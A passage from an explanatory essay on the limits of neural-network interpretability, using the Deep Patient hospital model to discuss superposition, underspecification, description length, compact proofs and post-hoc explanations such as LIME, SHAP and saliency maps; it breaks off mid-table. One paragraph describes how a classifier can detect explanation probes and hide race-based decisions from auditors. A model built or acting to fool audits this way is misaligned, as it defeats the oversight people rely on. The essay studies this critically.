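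Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over whether networks can calculate with overlapping features as well as store them. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden units to apply the same simple function to each of 100 separate inputs, and it did better than a network that handled 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the set-up had slightly mixed the inputs, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing but penalized large errors more heavily. Their network shared its units, with each function using five to seven of them and each unit serving 10 to 12 functions. The same task therefore produced a network that was either fairly easy or hard to read, depending on how the researchers scored errors.

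The revision most relevant to hospital records comes from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026). In most of the original experiments, features occurred independently, and their overlap caused interference that the rectifier had to filter out. Prieto and colleagues instead trained small networks to store which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of real text. Words that tend to occur together ended up with similar directions, and the overlap was useful because "December" in a passage, for instance, helped restore "Christmas". The months formed a circle, as other researchers had seen in full-sized language models. The effect was stronger in networks with few units and in those trained with weight decay.

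Hospital records contain many such correlations, like the one between a diabetes code and diabetes drugs, so much of the overlap in Deep Patient's units may well reflect real medical connections. The mixture in a unit would then be less arbitrary than the toy example with pregnancies and cataracts suggests, but it would still be hard to separate, because closely related features would be the hardest to tell apart.

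More units don't necessarily reduce the overlap between features. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, doubling the number of hidden units doubled the number of features that the network stored, as long as there were far more features to store than units. The largest current models have around a trillion parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers), nearly 50,000 times as many as Deep Patient, which has about 21 million weights. Reading a trillion parameters at one per second would take more than 31,000 years. If large models behave like the networks in the experiments, they have more features to find and no less overlap.

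### Equally accurate networks, different reasons

Even if someone worked out why Deep Patient gave a patient a high score, a network retrained from different random starting weights could give that patient a similar score for a different reason.

Some differences between two training runs are trivial. The 500 units of a layer can be put in about 10¹¹³⁴ different orders without changing any prediction, so the 77th unit in one run has no particular connection to the 77th in another. But two runs can also produce different rules. If every patient on a certain drug at a hospital also gets a certain test, and nobody else gets it, a model could put a weight of 1 on the drug and 0 on the test, or 0 and 1, or 0.5 on each. All three models would give each patient there the same score, so data from that hospital can't distinguish them. At a clinic that prescribes the drug without the test, the same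 patient would score 1, 0 or 0.5. The reason for a high score at the first hospital would be the drug for the first model, the test for the second and both for the third.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They tested for this by training models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed (which sets the starting weights), and then changing the test data in ways meant to reveal what each model relied on.

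One of their cases used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The team trained 15 networks, using three designs with five random seeds each. The networks performed similarly on ordinary test data, scoring from 34.59 to 36.61 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

D'Amour and colleagues then shifted the recorded times of day in the test data. In a second version, they also removed blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. Kidney injury was about equally common at all hours in these records, but doctors order routine tests in the morning and extra ones for patients they are worried about. The changes should have had little effect on a network that relied on the patient's physiology. Instead, performance fell and the gaps between the networks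 widened, most when the team made both changes.

Two networks had the same design and differed only in their random seeds, but one was far more sensitive to the changes than the other. Both networks had some risk scores cross the alarm threshold, but mostly for different patients or at different times. A hospital comparing the usual accuracy figures before the changes would have had little reason to prefer one network to the other.

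The experiment has limits. The hour of a test can carry some medical information, since kidney function varies over the day. The data had also been altered to protect privacy, so the team offered the results as a study of method. The 15 networks had three different designs, so the spread across them reflects design as well as chance. Comparing the two networks that differed only by seed avoids this problem. That comparison is also more relevant to Deep Patient, because a retrained copy of that model might rank patients just as well while relying much more or much less on how often doctors ordered tests.

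Text models behaved similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one standard test. On most of the harder tests, which removed superficial clues or added distractions such as spelling errors, the copies' scores were much further apart. A copy's score on the standard test was usually a poor guide to its scores on the harder ones.

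Retraining a model doesn't always change the reasons for its predictions. *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026) compared three training runs for each of two models of how immune cells recognize their targets, and found similar explanations across runs. In *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), however, training image networks with the same set-up and kind of data but three different seeds led to three different patterns of explanation. The difference may depend partly on the amount of data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) examined a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. On smaller data sets, including one on diabetes, retraining the model generally changed the division more than rerunning the method on the same model did, while on two larger ones, rerunning the method made more difference. This fits the example of the drug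 and the test, since a larger data set is more likely to include patients who have one without the other.

Because underspecification leaves many equally accurate models to choose from, D'Amour and colleagues conclude that people can impose further requirements without necessarily losing accuracy. In a preliminary trial, a kidney model that never received the time of day performed as well on ordinary test data as one that did. People could also choose a simpler model from the equally accurate ones.

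Even a single trained network may have more than one correct description. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms, and raises the possibility that many different splits would be equally faithful to what the network computes. If so, two careful investigators could divide the same network into different parts and both be right.

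## When a long computation has a short description

A network can have several correct descriptions, none of them short enough for a person to use. Deep Patient's developers had no short description of their network. The tools of 2016 may have been too weak to find one, or none may exist, in which case better tools won't help.

### Length, accuracy and readability

A summary of a computation is a far shorter description that lets a person predict the computation's outputs, and how they would change, to a stated accuracy. It therefore has to be short, accurate and readable, and a description can easily have only two of these properties. A summary is accurate if it agrees with the model, even if the model is wrong about the patients.

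An untrained network the size of Deep Patient can be described exactly on one page. Software normally sets the initial weights with a random-number generator, so the generator's code and one starting number determine every weight. But nobody could use that description to predict an output without generating all 21 million weights and doing the multiplications. The claim "patients with many psychiatric visits get high schizophrenia scores" is short and readable, but it could easily be wrong about half the high scores. A decision tree with 10,000 branches may be accurate, and readable along each path, but it is long.

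A summary's stated accuracy can also mislead, since a rule that never flags anyone can agree with a model about most patients. A summary also has to stay correct when circumstances change. If a drug and a test always go together, a rule based on the drug and a rule based on the test agree about every patient, but they disagree about what would happen if doctors stopped ordering the test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that people can only interpret a network at a chosen level of precision, using a chosen measure of precision. The right choice depends on the purpose, since guaranteeing that a system is safe takes a more precise explanation than roughly monitoring it.

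Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, measure both the length and the accuracy of an explanation in bits. They use the principle of minimum description length, which adds the explanation's own length to the length of the corrections needed to make it match the model exactly. Suppose a model answers yes or no for each of a million patients, and a 2,000-bit rule reproduces all but 1% of the answers. An efficient list of the exceptions takes about 81,000 bits, for a total of 83,000. A 20,000-bit rule that gets only 0.1% wrong needs about 11,000 bits of corrections, for a total of 31,000. The longer rule has the lower total, though a doctor might well prefer the shorter one. Gauderis and colleagues therefore have the user set the largest acceptable error and look for the simplest explanation within that limit, rather than minimizing the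 total.

### Why most strings of bits have no short description

A file of weights is a string of bits, and there are 2ⁿ different strings of n bits. Suppose we want to shorten them by more than k bits, so that each description has fewer than n − k bits. The number of available descriptions, from the empty one upward, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1) = 2^(n−k) − 1.

Each description can stand for only one string, since otherwise a reader couldn't tell which string the writer meant. There are 2^(n−k) − 1 descriptions of fewer than n − k bits, so at most that many of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits can have one, which is fewer than one in 2^k. With n = 10 and k = 3, for example, there are 1,024 strings but only 127 descriptions of fewer than 7 bits, so fewer than one string in eight can have one.

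This holds for any description language, as long as people agree on it before they see the string. Otherwise someone could define the letter A as Deep Patient's weights, which would only move the 21 million numbers into the language's dictionary.

Deep Patient's encoders have 21,036,000 weights, which take up about 673 million bits at 32 bits each. A 5,000-word text takes up 240,000 bits, at six characters a word (counting the space) and eight bits a character. Of all the possible values of these weights, fewer than one in 2^672,911,999 (a number with more than 200 million digits) can be described exactly in a text that short.

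### From random weights to trained ones

It is tempting to conclude that Deep Patient has no summary. The argument would go like this:

1. Almost no setting of a network's weights has a short description.
2. A trained network is a typical setting of the weights.
3. A summary has to determine the weights exactly.
4. So a trained network has no summary.

Counting proves the claim about weight settings in general, but training fits a network's weights to records full of regularities instead of drawing them at random.

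Trained networks also compress well. Han, Mao and Dally, in *Deep Compression* (2015), deleted the connections with small weights from image-recognition networks (pruning), made the remaining weights share a small set of values (quantization), and retrained the networks to repair the damage. One network, AlexNet, shrank from 240 megabytes to 6.9, a factor of 35, with no loss of accuracy. This is evidence against two of the premises, because the original weights contained a great deal that the task didn't need, and a description could leave it out and still be useful, as the small network was without being an exact copy. But accuracy here means the share of photographs labeled correctly. Two networks can have the same accuracy and still label particular photographs differently, so the small network may be a less exact substitute for the large one than the result suggests.

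Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, describe the training of language models as lossy compression, which keeps what matters for some purpose and drops the rest, as an MP3 file drops sounds outside the range of human hearing. They tracked a seven-billion-parameter model during training and estimated how much its internal activity revealed about its input and about the text that followed. The activity first gained information about the following text, then lost information about the input that didn't help predict that text. Smaller models struggled with this later stage. These measurements weaken the case for treating trained networks as random draws. But they don't measure the length of the weight file, and a network could discard nearly all of its input by a rule that takes millions of numbers to write down.

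A summary only has to match the model's behavior to within a tolerance, so the premise that it must determine every weight is also false. Ignoring the order of the 500 units in a layer saves only about 3,800 bits, but rounding each weight from 32 bits to 8 would save 505 million bits, if the predictions stayed within the tolerance.

Tolerating a few errors would not be enough to make a summary short, however, if trained networks computed typical rules. Consider the rules that give a yes or no to each record with 20 yes-or-no entries. There are 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, possible records, and a rule can give either answer for each one, so most rules take about 1.05 million bits to describe. For most of them, a description that is right about only 99% of the records still takes about 964,000 bits. Only unusual rules allow large savings. Whether a trained network has a short summary therefore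 depends mostly on how unusual its rule is, and we can't determine that by counting rules.

So the argument fails, but refuting it doesn't give us a summary of Deep Patient. If Deep Patient compressed as well as AlexNet did, its encoders would still take up about 19 million bits, as much as 80 texts of 5,000 words each.

### Small files that nobody can read

Those 80 texts would not be readable either. A pruned and quantized network is a list of positions and codes, and the effect of each number still depends on the others. Better compression generally makes a file look more random, because any visible pattern would allow an even shorter file.

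Compression can even make a network harder to read. The toy network that stored pregnancy care, broken bones and cataract surgery in two overlapping units needed six weights. A network with a separate unit for each feature would need nine weights, six of them zero, but would be easier to read.

Gauderis and colleagues split the complexity of an explanation into two measures. The first is the length of a description of the network's parts and wiring, which a computer can calculate. The second is the difficulty of connecting those parts to concepts a person already has, which varies from person to person. Dividing a network into simpler parts improves the explanation only if it shortens the description by at least as much as it adds to the difficulty. The parts' labels must also be informative, since "a mathematical function" would be true of every part. Gauderis and colleagues therefore require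 that someone could rebuild each part, to within the tolerance, from its explanation alone.

### Succinct algorithms and explanatory optimism

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, extends the counting argument from strings to algorithms. An algorithm here is a chart of steps, each labeled with an operation such as "take the remainder when x is divided by y". A program implements the algorithm if replacing each label with working code produces that program. A complete list of a network's weights would qualify as an algorithm under this definition. That seems wrong to Seiller, because people also expect an algorithm to be intelligible and easy to pass on, so Seiller adds a limit on length. A program of size n has a succinct algorithm if it implements one of size f(n) or less, where f is some function that grows more slowly than n. If f is the square root, a succinct algorithm for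 a program of size 1,000,000 has size 1,000 or less. It follows by counting that the share of programs of size n that have a succinct algorithm tends to zero as n grows.

The counting works only with a fixed procedure for turning algorithms into programs. If a label could stand for any code, a chart with the single step "run Deep Patient" would be a succinct algorithm for Deep Patient. Seiller mentions such a procedure but doesn't include it in the formal definition. With that condition, the result is a theorem for programs but not for networks. Seiller writes only that the theorem "suggests" that generic parameter settings should not be expected to have succinct algorithms. Seiller considers it an open question whether trained networks have them, and one possible way to answer it is to look for structure in the training data.

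Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed an opposing conjecture, explanatory optimism. In its weak form, people can understand most of an intelligence's important behavior "within some explanatory complexity class". In its strong form, they can understand everything that is important for that behavior. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which people could not understand however they were explained. Such a network might have a short description in terms of those concepts but none that people could understand.

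Ayonrinde and Jaburi state that they offer no arguments for the conjecture. They also leave others to define the complexity class and "most", and until someone does, it is hard to see what would count as evidence. The strong form allows people sufficient time, memory aids and other tools. With a notebook and a little over a week, a person can already work through all of Deep Patient's multiplications for one patient. The conjecture is nearly trivial if that counts as understanding, but it is a bold and so far unsupported claim if understanding requires a person to grasp the whole computation in an afternoon.

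Gauderis and colleagues use the weak form to explain why compression often seems to produce readable parts. A network that performs well must have picked up regularities in its task, and people may understand the task through the same regularities. They therefore propose measuring description length with a code that gives short descriptions to the structures they expect people to find easy, such as sparse connections or hierarchies. They prove that if the code ranks structures in the same order as their ease of interpretation, shortening the description never makes the overall explanation worse. The proof doesn't depend on explanatory optimism, but it requires a code with the right ranking, and they give no way to be sure that a code has it.

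They also cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently splits into a manageable number of pieces, each depending on only a few variables. Such a split may not help a person understand the calculation, since Deep Patient's 640,000 multiplications for a patient, each with two inputs, are already a split of that kind.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has a different reason to doubt that networks have summaries. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he called a computation irreducible if no method can find its result in far fewer steps than running it. One of his main examples, Rule 30, repeatedly recolors a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next color depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors, so a table with eight entries defines the rule. Yet a single black cell grows into a pattern whose middle column looks random.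 In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram argued that training finds pieces of irreducible computation that happen to fit the task, so people generally shouldn't expect a readable account of how a network succeeds.

One problem with this view is that irreducibility concerns the number of steps, and Deep Patient doesn't take many. A computer can do 640,000 multiplications in a fraction of a second, so nobody needs a shortcut. People still lack a short account of why those steps give a high score. Rule 30 has the opposite problem, since its complete description takes eight bits and the only difficulty is the running time.

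Irreducibility is also hard to prove. Wolfram inferred it for Rule 30 largely from experiments, and in 2019 he offered prizes for answering basic questions about the rule, including whether a shortcut exists.

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld raised a further objection in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004). They studied systems like Rule 30, grouping the cells into blocks and ignoring some of the detail inside each block. For many systems, they could predict the blocks correctly with a simpler rule. This worked even for at least one system that they regarded as irreducible and that can carry out any computation. So a process with no shortcut for predicting every detail can still have a predictable outline, and a summary may need only the outline.

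Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a theory of neural networks to work in roughly this way. They attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity, since researchers can record every weight and every step of training, and they believe there are regularities beneath the complexity. They look to physics, where statistical mechanics describes the overall state of a system without following each particle. But most of the regularities they have in mind are aggregates, such as how a network's error falls as the network grows. A theory of that sort might one day explain why Deep Patient's average AUC was 0.773 without helping a doctor understand why one patient scored 0.64 for schizophrenia.

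### Proving that a summary is right

Researchers have summarized a few very small networks, including one that does modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock). In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to measure how good such a summary is. Someone who knows nothing about a network can prove how accurate it is only by running it on every possible input. Understanding the network should make most of that work unnecessary, so a better understanding should give a shorter proof.

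Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, and the networks got 99.92% of them right on average. The researchers then worked out how. A network gives more weight, called attention, to larger numbers and copies the number with the most attention. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the largest number is 41 and the next largest is 40, then 41 gets about 77% of the attention. If the next largest is 38, then 41 gets about 98%.

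That is a short, readable summary. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of using it in a proof that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | What it relies on | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about how the network works | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network's division into three separate paths | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
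| Sub-cubic | The whole summary | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The cubic proof is shorter because the team had to check only certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers in them. They showed that if the network is right about those lists, it must also be right about a list of four numbers. The sub-cubic proof also handles many small numbers together and assumes the worst case for whatever it doesn't check.

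The guarantees are lower limits. The networks are right 99.92% of the time, but the shortest of these three proofs can establish only 70.2%. At one operation per second, brute force would take about 4.5 million years, the cubic proof just over a year and the sub-cubic proof 24 days. Going from brute force to the cubic proof cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Cutting the work by a further factor of 16 lowers it by another 25 points. The quality of the summary mattered as well as the length of the proof. One group of proofs treated attention as depending only on a number's size, and their guarantees were better for the networks that fitted this description more closely.

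The main obstacle was noise, the small leftover effects of weights that the summary doesn't explain. In practice these effects mostly don't accumulate, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they do. When Gross and colleagues simplified several sets of weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. They speculate that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors stay small. If so, a summary can be correct without having a short proof.

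Ayonrinde and Jaburi note in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) that compact proofs can grade a mechanistic explanation produced by any other method. The proofs don't supply the explanation, and they need a definition of the right answer for every input. Finding the largest of four numbers has such a definition, but no formula defines which patients will develop schizophrenia. For Deep Patient, a proof could at most show that a summary agrees with the model.

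### How hard it is to find an explanation

A short explanation may exist but take too long to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines how the time needed to answer certain questions about a model's decision grows with the size of the model. The models it covers turn a list of yes-or-no entries into a yes-or-no decision.

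| Question | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Network with hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the fewest entries one could change to reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these particular entries settle the decision, whatever the others are? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of entries that settles it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| If some entries are blank, how many ways of filling them in give a yes? | Easy | Hard, but easy to approximate | Hard, even to approximate |

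"Easy" means some method always finishes in time bounded by a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means nobody knows such a method and most computer scientists believe there isn't one, though they haven't proved it.

With a weighted sum, it is easy to find which entries to change to reverse a decision. Suppose three entries are present, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the decision is yes if the total is at least 3.5. The total is 6, and removing the entry with the largest weight lowers it to 3 and reverses the decision. In general, one can sort the entries by how much each supports the decision and change them in that order until the decision reverses. This method can fail when the model has hidden units. In the exclusive-or example of a drug and its test, changing either entry alone alters the score, but changing both restores it.

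Without a shortcut, one has to try combinations. A record with 284 entries contains about 8 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten, and testing them all at a million groups per second would take about 25,000 years.

Finding the smallest set of entries that settles a decision is hard even for a decision tree, which people usually consider readable. For a weighted sum of hundreds of similar entries, the smallest such set is easy to find, but it may contain more than a hundred entries, which is too many to be helpful. For this reason, Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability.

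Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about circuits, which are parts of a network that account for some of its behavior. They found that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable, and that many of these remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough. Some more modest versions are tractable.

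All these results concern the worst case. To prove that a question is hard, Barceló and colleagues show that networks can encode puzzles already known to be hard, such as placing guards on the fewest street corners so that every street has a guard on at least one end. A method that answered the question quickly for every network would therefore solve those puzzles quickly too. But training on hospital records doesn't produce such networks, and software routinely solves large practical cases of problems that are hard in the worst case, such as drawing up timetables. A doctor may also be satisfied with a list of 12 entries when 10 would have been enough. None of this proves that trained networks are easy cases, and they may be hard for other reasons.

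Experience with circuits so far is mixed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers trained tiny networks to act as logic gates and tried to list every circuit that reproduced the behavior perfectly. Even at this size there were so many candidates that they considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components. The number of possible interpretations of a single circuit grew exponentially with its size. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes CircuitLasso, a method for much larger networks that avoids trying every combination. Its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the network that it examines, which is manageable. A manageable running time does not guarantee that the resulting circuit is the smallest one, or that a person could read it.

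## Explanations produced after the prediction, and whether they are faithful

A doctor who can't get a short description of a whole network might settle for an explanation of one prediction. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that runs after the model has made its prediction and doesn't change the model. It usually lists inputs with a number beside each, such as "psychiatric admission, +0.2".

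An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Suppose a network gives a patient a high schizophrenia score mostly because doctors ordered many blood tests. An explanation that lists social withdrawal and a family history of psychosis would be plausible but unfaithful. One that lists the blood tests would be faithful, though a psychiatrist might find it absurd. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong prediction.

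Asking people to rate explanations therefore doesn't measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's computation wouldn't need the explanation. Explanations can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

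### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It fits a simple model to the complicated one's behavior around a single case. LIME never looks at the weights and only needs to be able to run the model. For a hospital record, it would work like this:

1. Treat the record as a list of entries, each of which can be present or removed.
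2. Make several thousand altered copies, removing a random selection of entries from each.
3. Run the model on every copy and note the score.
4. Give each copy an importance of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original record and σ is a width that the user chooses. Copies close to the original count most.
5. Find the weighted sum of a few entries, often ten, that best reproduces the scores.

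LIME finds the simple model g, a weighted sum, that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). The weights in that sum are the explanation. Here f is the original model, L is the squared error of g on altered copies of the input, π is the importance of each copy, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop.

The entries an explanation cites have to mean something to the reader. Deep Patient's forests receive 500 unnamed numbers, so learning that the 212th raised a patient's score would not help. LIME avoids this problem by removing named entries from copies of the original record and running each copy through the network and then the forests.

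Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on classifiers of book and DVD reviews that they had trained to use at most ten words for any one review. They knew which words the classifiers used, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. The result is good, but this test was easier than explaining a prediction from a hospital record, which may depend slightly on each of hundreds of entries.

The list also depends partly on chance. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies random sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's results. A record with 284 entries has about 3 × 10⁸⁵ possible altered copies, so two runs that each sample 5,000 of them will have hardly any in common, and their top-ten lists may differ.

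### Shapley values

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each contributed. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this method to predictions and called the result SHAP. SHAP treats the inputs as the team and the difference between this patient's score and the average score as the winnings.

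Imagine revealing a patient's entries to the model one at a time and noting how much each one changes the expected score. The size of the change depends on the order, so the Shapley value of an entry is its average change over all possible orders. For entry i, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of entries that leaves out i. Here n is the number of entries, |S| is the number of entries in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only the entries in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the entries in S come before i. With three entries there are six orders, and entry i comes first in two of them, so the empty set gets a weight of 0! × 2! / 3! = 1/3.

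Lundberg and Lee showed that among explanations that give each entry a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties. The numbers add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average. A missing entry gets zero. If a model changes so that an entry's effect grows or stays the same in every combination with other entries, the entry's number doesn't fall. The proof identifies the best way to divide up a score by these criteria, but it doesn't show that dividing up a score is a good way to explain it.

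In practice, nobody computes the full formula for a long record because there are too many sets. One shortcut, Kernel SHAP, runs LIME with its own rule for weighting the altered copies. For a record with four entries, copies that keep one or three of them count 0.25 each, and copies that keep two count 0.125. Nearly empty copies count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME's usual rule gives more weight to the nearly complete ones.

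It is harder to decide how to score a patient when some entries are left out. The definition sets v(S) to the model's average score over patients who share the entries in S, but a hospital may have no other patient with the same 200 entries. A common approximation treats the inputs as independent and fills in the missing entries with values from other patients. This can produce a record of a man with a pregnancy scan, or of someone on insulin with no sign of diabetes. The model's scores for these unrealistic records then go into the explanation for the real patient.

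### One explanation, two computations

Suppose one model, the joint model, adds 0.4 to a patient's risk only if the record contains both a psychiatric admission and an antipsychotic drug. Another, the separate model, adds 0.2 for each.

| In the record | Joint model adds | Separate model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Admission only | 0 | 0.2 |
| Antipsychotic only | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.4 |

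For a patient with both entries, we can compare the score with that of an empty record. In the joint model, adding the admission first leaves the score unchanged, and adding it second raises the score by 0.4, for an average of 0.2. The same is true of the antipsychotic. In the separate model, each entry adds 0.2 in either order. SHAP therefore gives the same explanation for both models, with +0.2 for the admission and +0.2 for the antipsychotic.

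Suppose the hospital discovers that the admission belonged to somebody else and deletes it. A doctor who had read the explanation would expect 0.2 of the extra risk to remain. The doctor would be right about the separate model, but in the joint model none of the extra risk remains, even though the Shapley values were correct for both models.

LIME's result depends on the width. If all four versions of the record count equally, the best weighted sum gives each entry 0.2 for either model. This sum fits the separate model exactly but is off by 0.1 on every version of the record for the joint model. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users how well the weighted sum fits, and here that figure would be the only warning. If the width is so narrow that the empty record hardly counts, LIME gives each entry 0.4 for the joint model. These weights correctly predict the effect of removing one entry,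 but they add up to 0.8, twice the true total.

The problem is worse in the earlier exclusive-or example, where a drug and its blood test each raise the score only when the other is missing. For a patient with both, adding either entry first raises the score by 0.4, and adding the other then lowers it by 0.4. Each entry's effects average to zero across the two orders, so both Shapley values are zero, even though deleting either entry would raise the patient's score from 0.1 to 0.5.

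Adding a number for each pair of entries would fix both examples, but an average record has about 40,000 pairs, far too many for a doctor to read.

### Saliency maps from untrained networks

For images, the usual post-hoc explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. The simplest kind colors each pixel by its gradient, which is how much the model's score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Many variants produce cleaner maps.

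In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downward, and drew the maps again. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change.

When the team scrambled layers of the network, the plain gradient maps changed, and so did those from GradCAM, a method that highlights broad regions. The maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, stayed nearly the same however many layers the team scrambled. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a photograph without using a trained network.

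Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, gave a mixed result. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the model's layers were randomized, but whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction had become random almost as soon as the randomization began. The method adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's total by its difference from blank. A pixel that is blank in the real image gets zero whatever the model's weights are, so the shape of the image remains visible.

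Similarly, if Integrated Gradients compared a patient's hospital record with an empty one, it would assign zero attribution to the roughly 40,800 descriptors that an average patient doesn't have. Everything it highlighted would come from the patient's own history, and a doctor may find the list convincing for that reason alone.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained networks to memorize them. The networks memorized the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, as if the network recognized it.

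Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images might explain the earlier result. An ordinary test picture contains one centered object, and even an untrained network may respond mainly to that object, so good maps of the trained and untrained networks would look about the same. They designed tasks to avoid this. In one, each image contained two kinds of object, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one, so it passed the check, as did plain gradients.

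Yona and Greenfeld's reply shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, which the original result had seemed to rule out. But it doesn't make the method reliable for ordinary photographs. If the map of a particular photograph looks the same for a trained network and a random one, it can't show what the trained network learned, whatever the reason for the similarity. They concluded that the test may be too weak a basis for choosing between methods.

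DeepLift SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, has passed the same test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that its maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. But misleading explanations can also pass this test. The Shapley values of the joint model would change if someone scrambled its weights, yet they would still mislead the doctor who deleted an admission.

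### Deception and disagreement

LIME and Kernel SHAP explain a model by feeding it altered records, many of which look nothing like real ones. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. They built classifiers with one part that discriminated by a sensitive attribute such as race and another that used a harmless input. A detector sent real records to the first part and obviously artificial ones to the second. Because the explanation methods mostly tested the second part, they could attribute decisions based on race to the harmless input.

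Few hospitals need to worry that their own engineers are doing this. It matters more to outside auditors who can query a company's model but not inspect it. But even a model that wasn't designed to deceive has not been trained on records of men with pregnancy scans, and nobody knows whether its scores for them are related to its scores for real patients.

In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared several popular explanation methods and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most to the same prediction, and that people who used them had no principled way to choose between them. Two methods can disagree and both be correct. For the joint model, deleting an entry lowers the score by 0.4, while the entry's Shapley value is 0.2. Both numbers are right, but they measure different things, and a bar chart labeled "importance" doesn't show which one it plots.

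### What an attribution cannot tell you

For a large family of explanation methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a positive number beside an input does not reliably mean that more of the input would raise the score, though people often read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for some comparison group. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, the number for an input depends only on that input's function. Both properties sound desirable, and Lundberg and Lee had presented completeness as an advantage of SHAP.

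For example, suppose a model's predicted risk depends only on the number of emergency visits, and the comparison group has equal numbers of patients with zero, one, two, three and four visits.

| Emergency visits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
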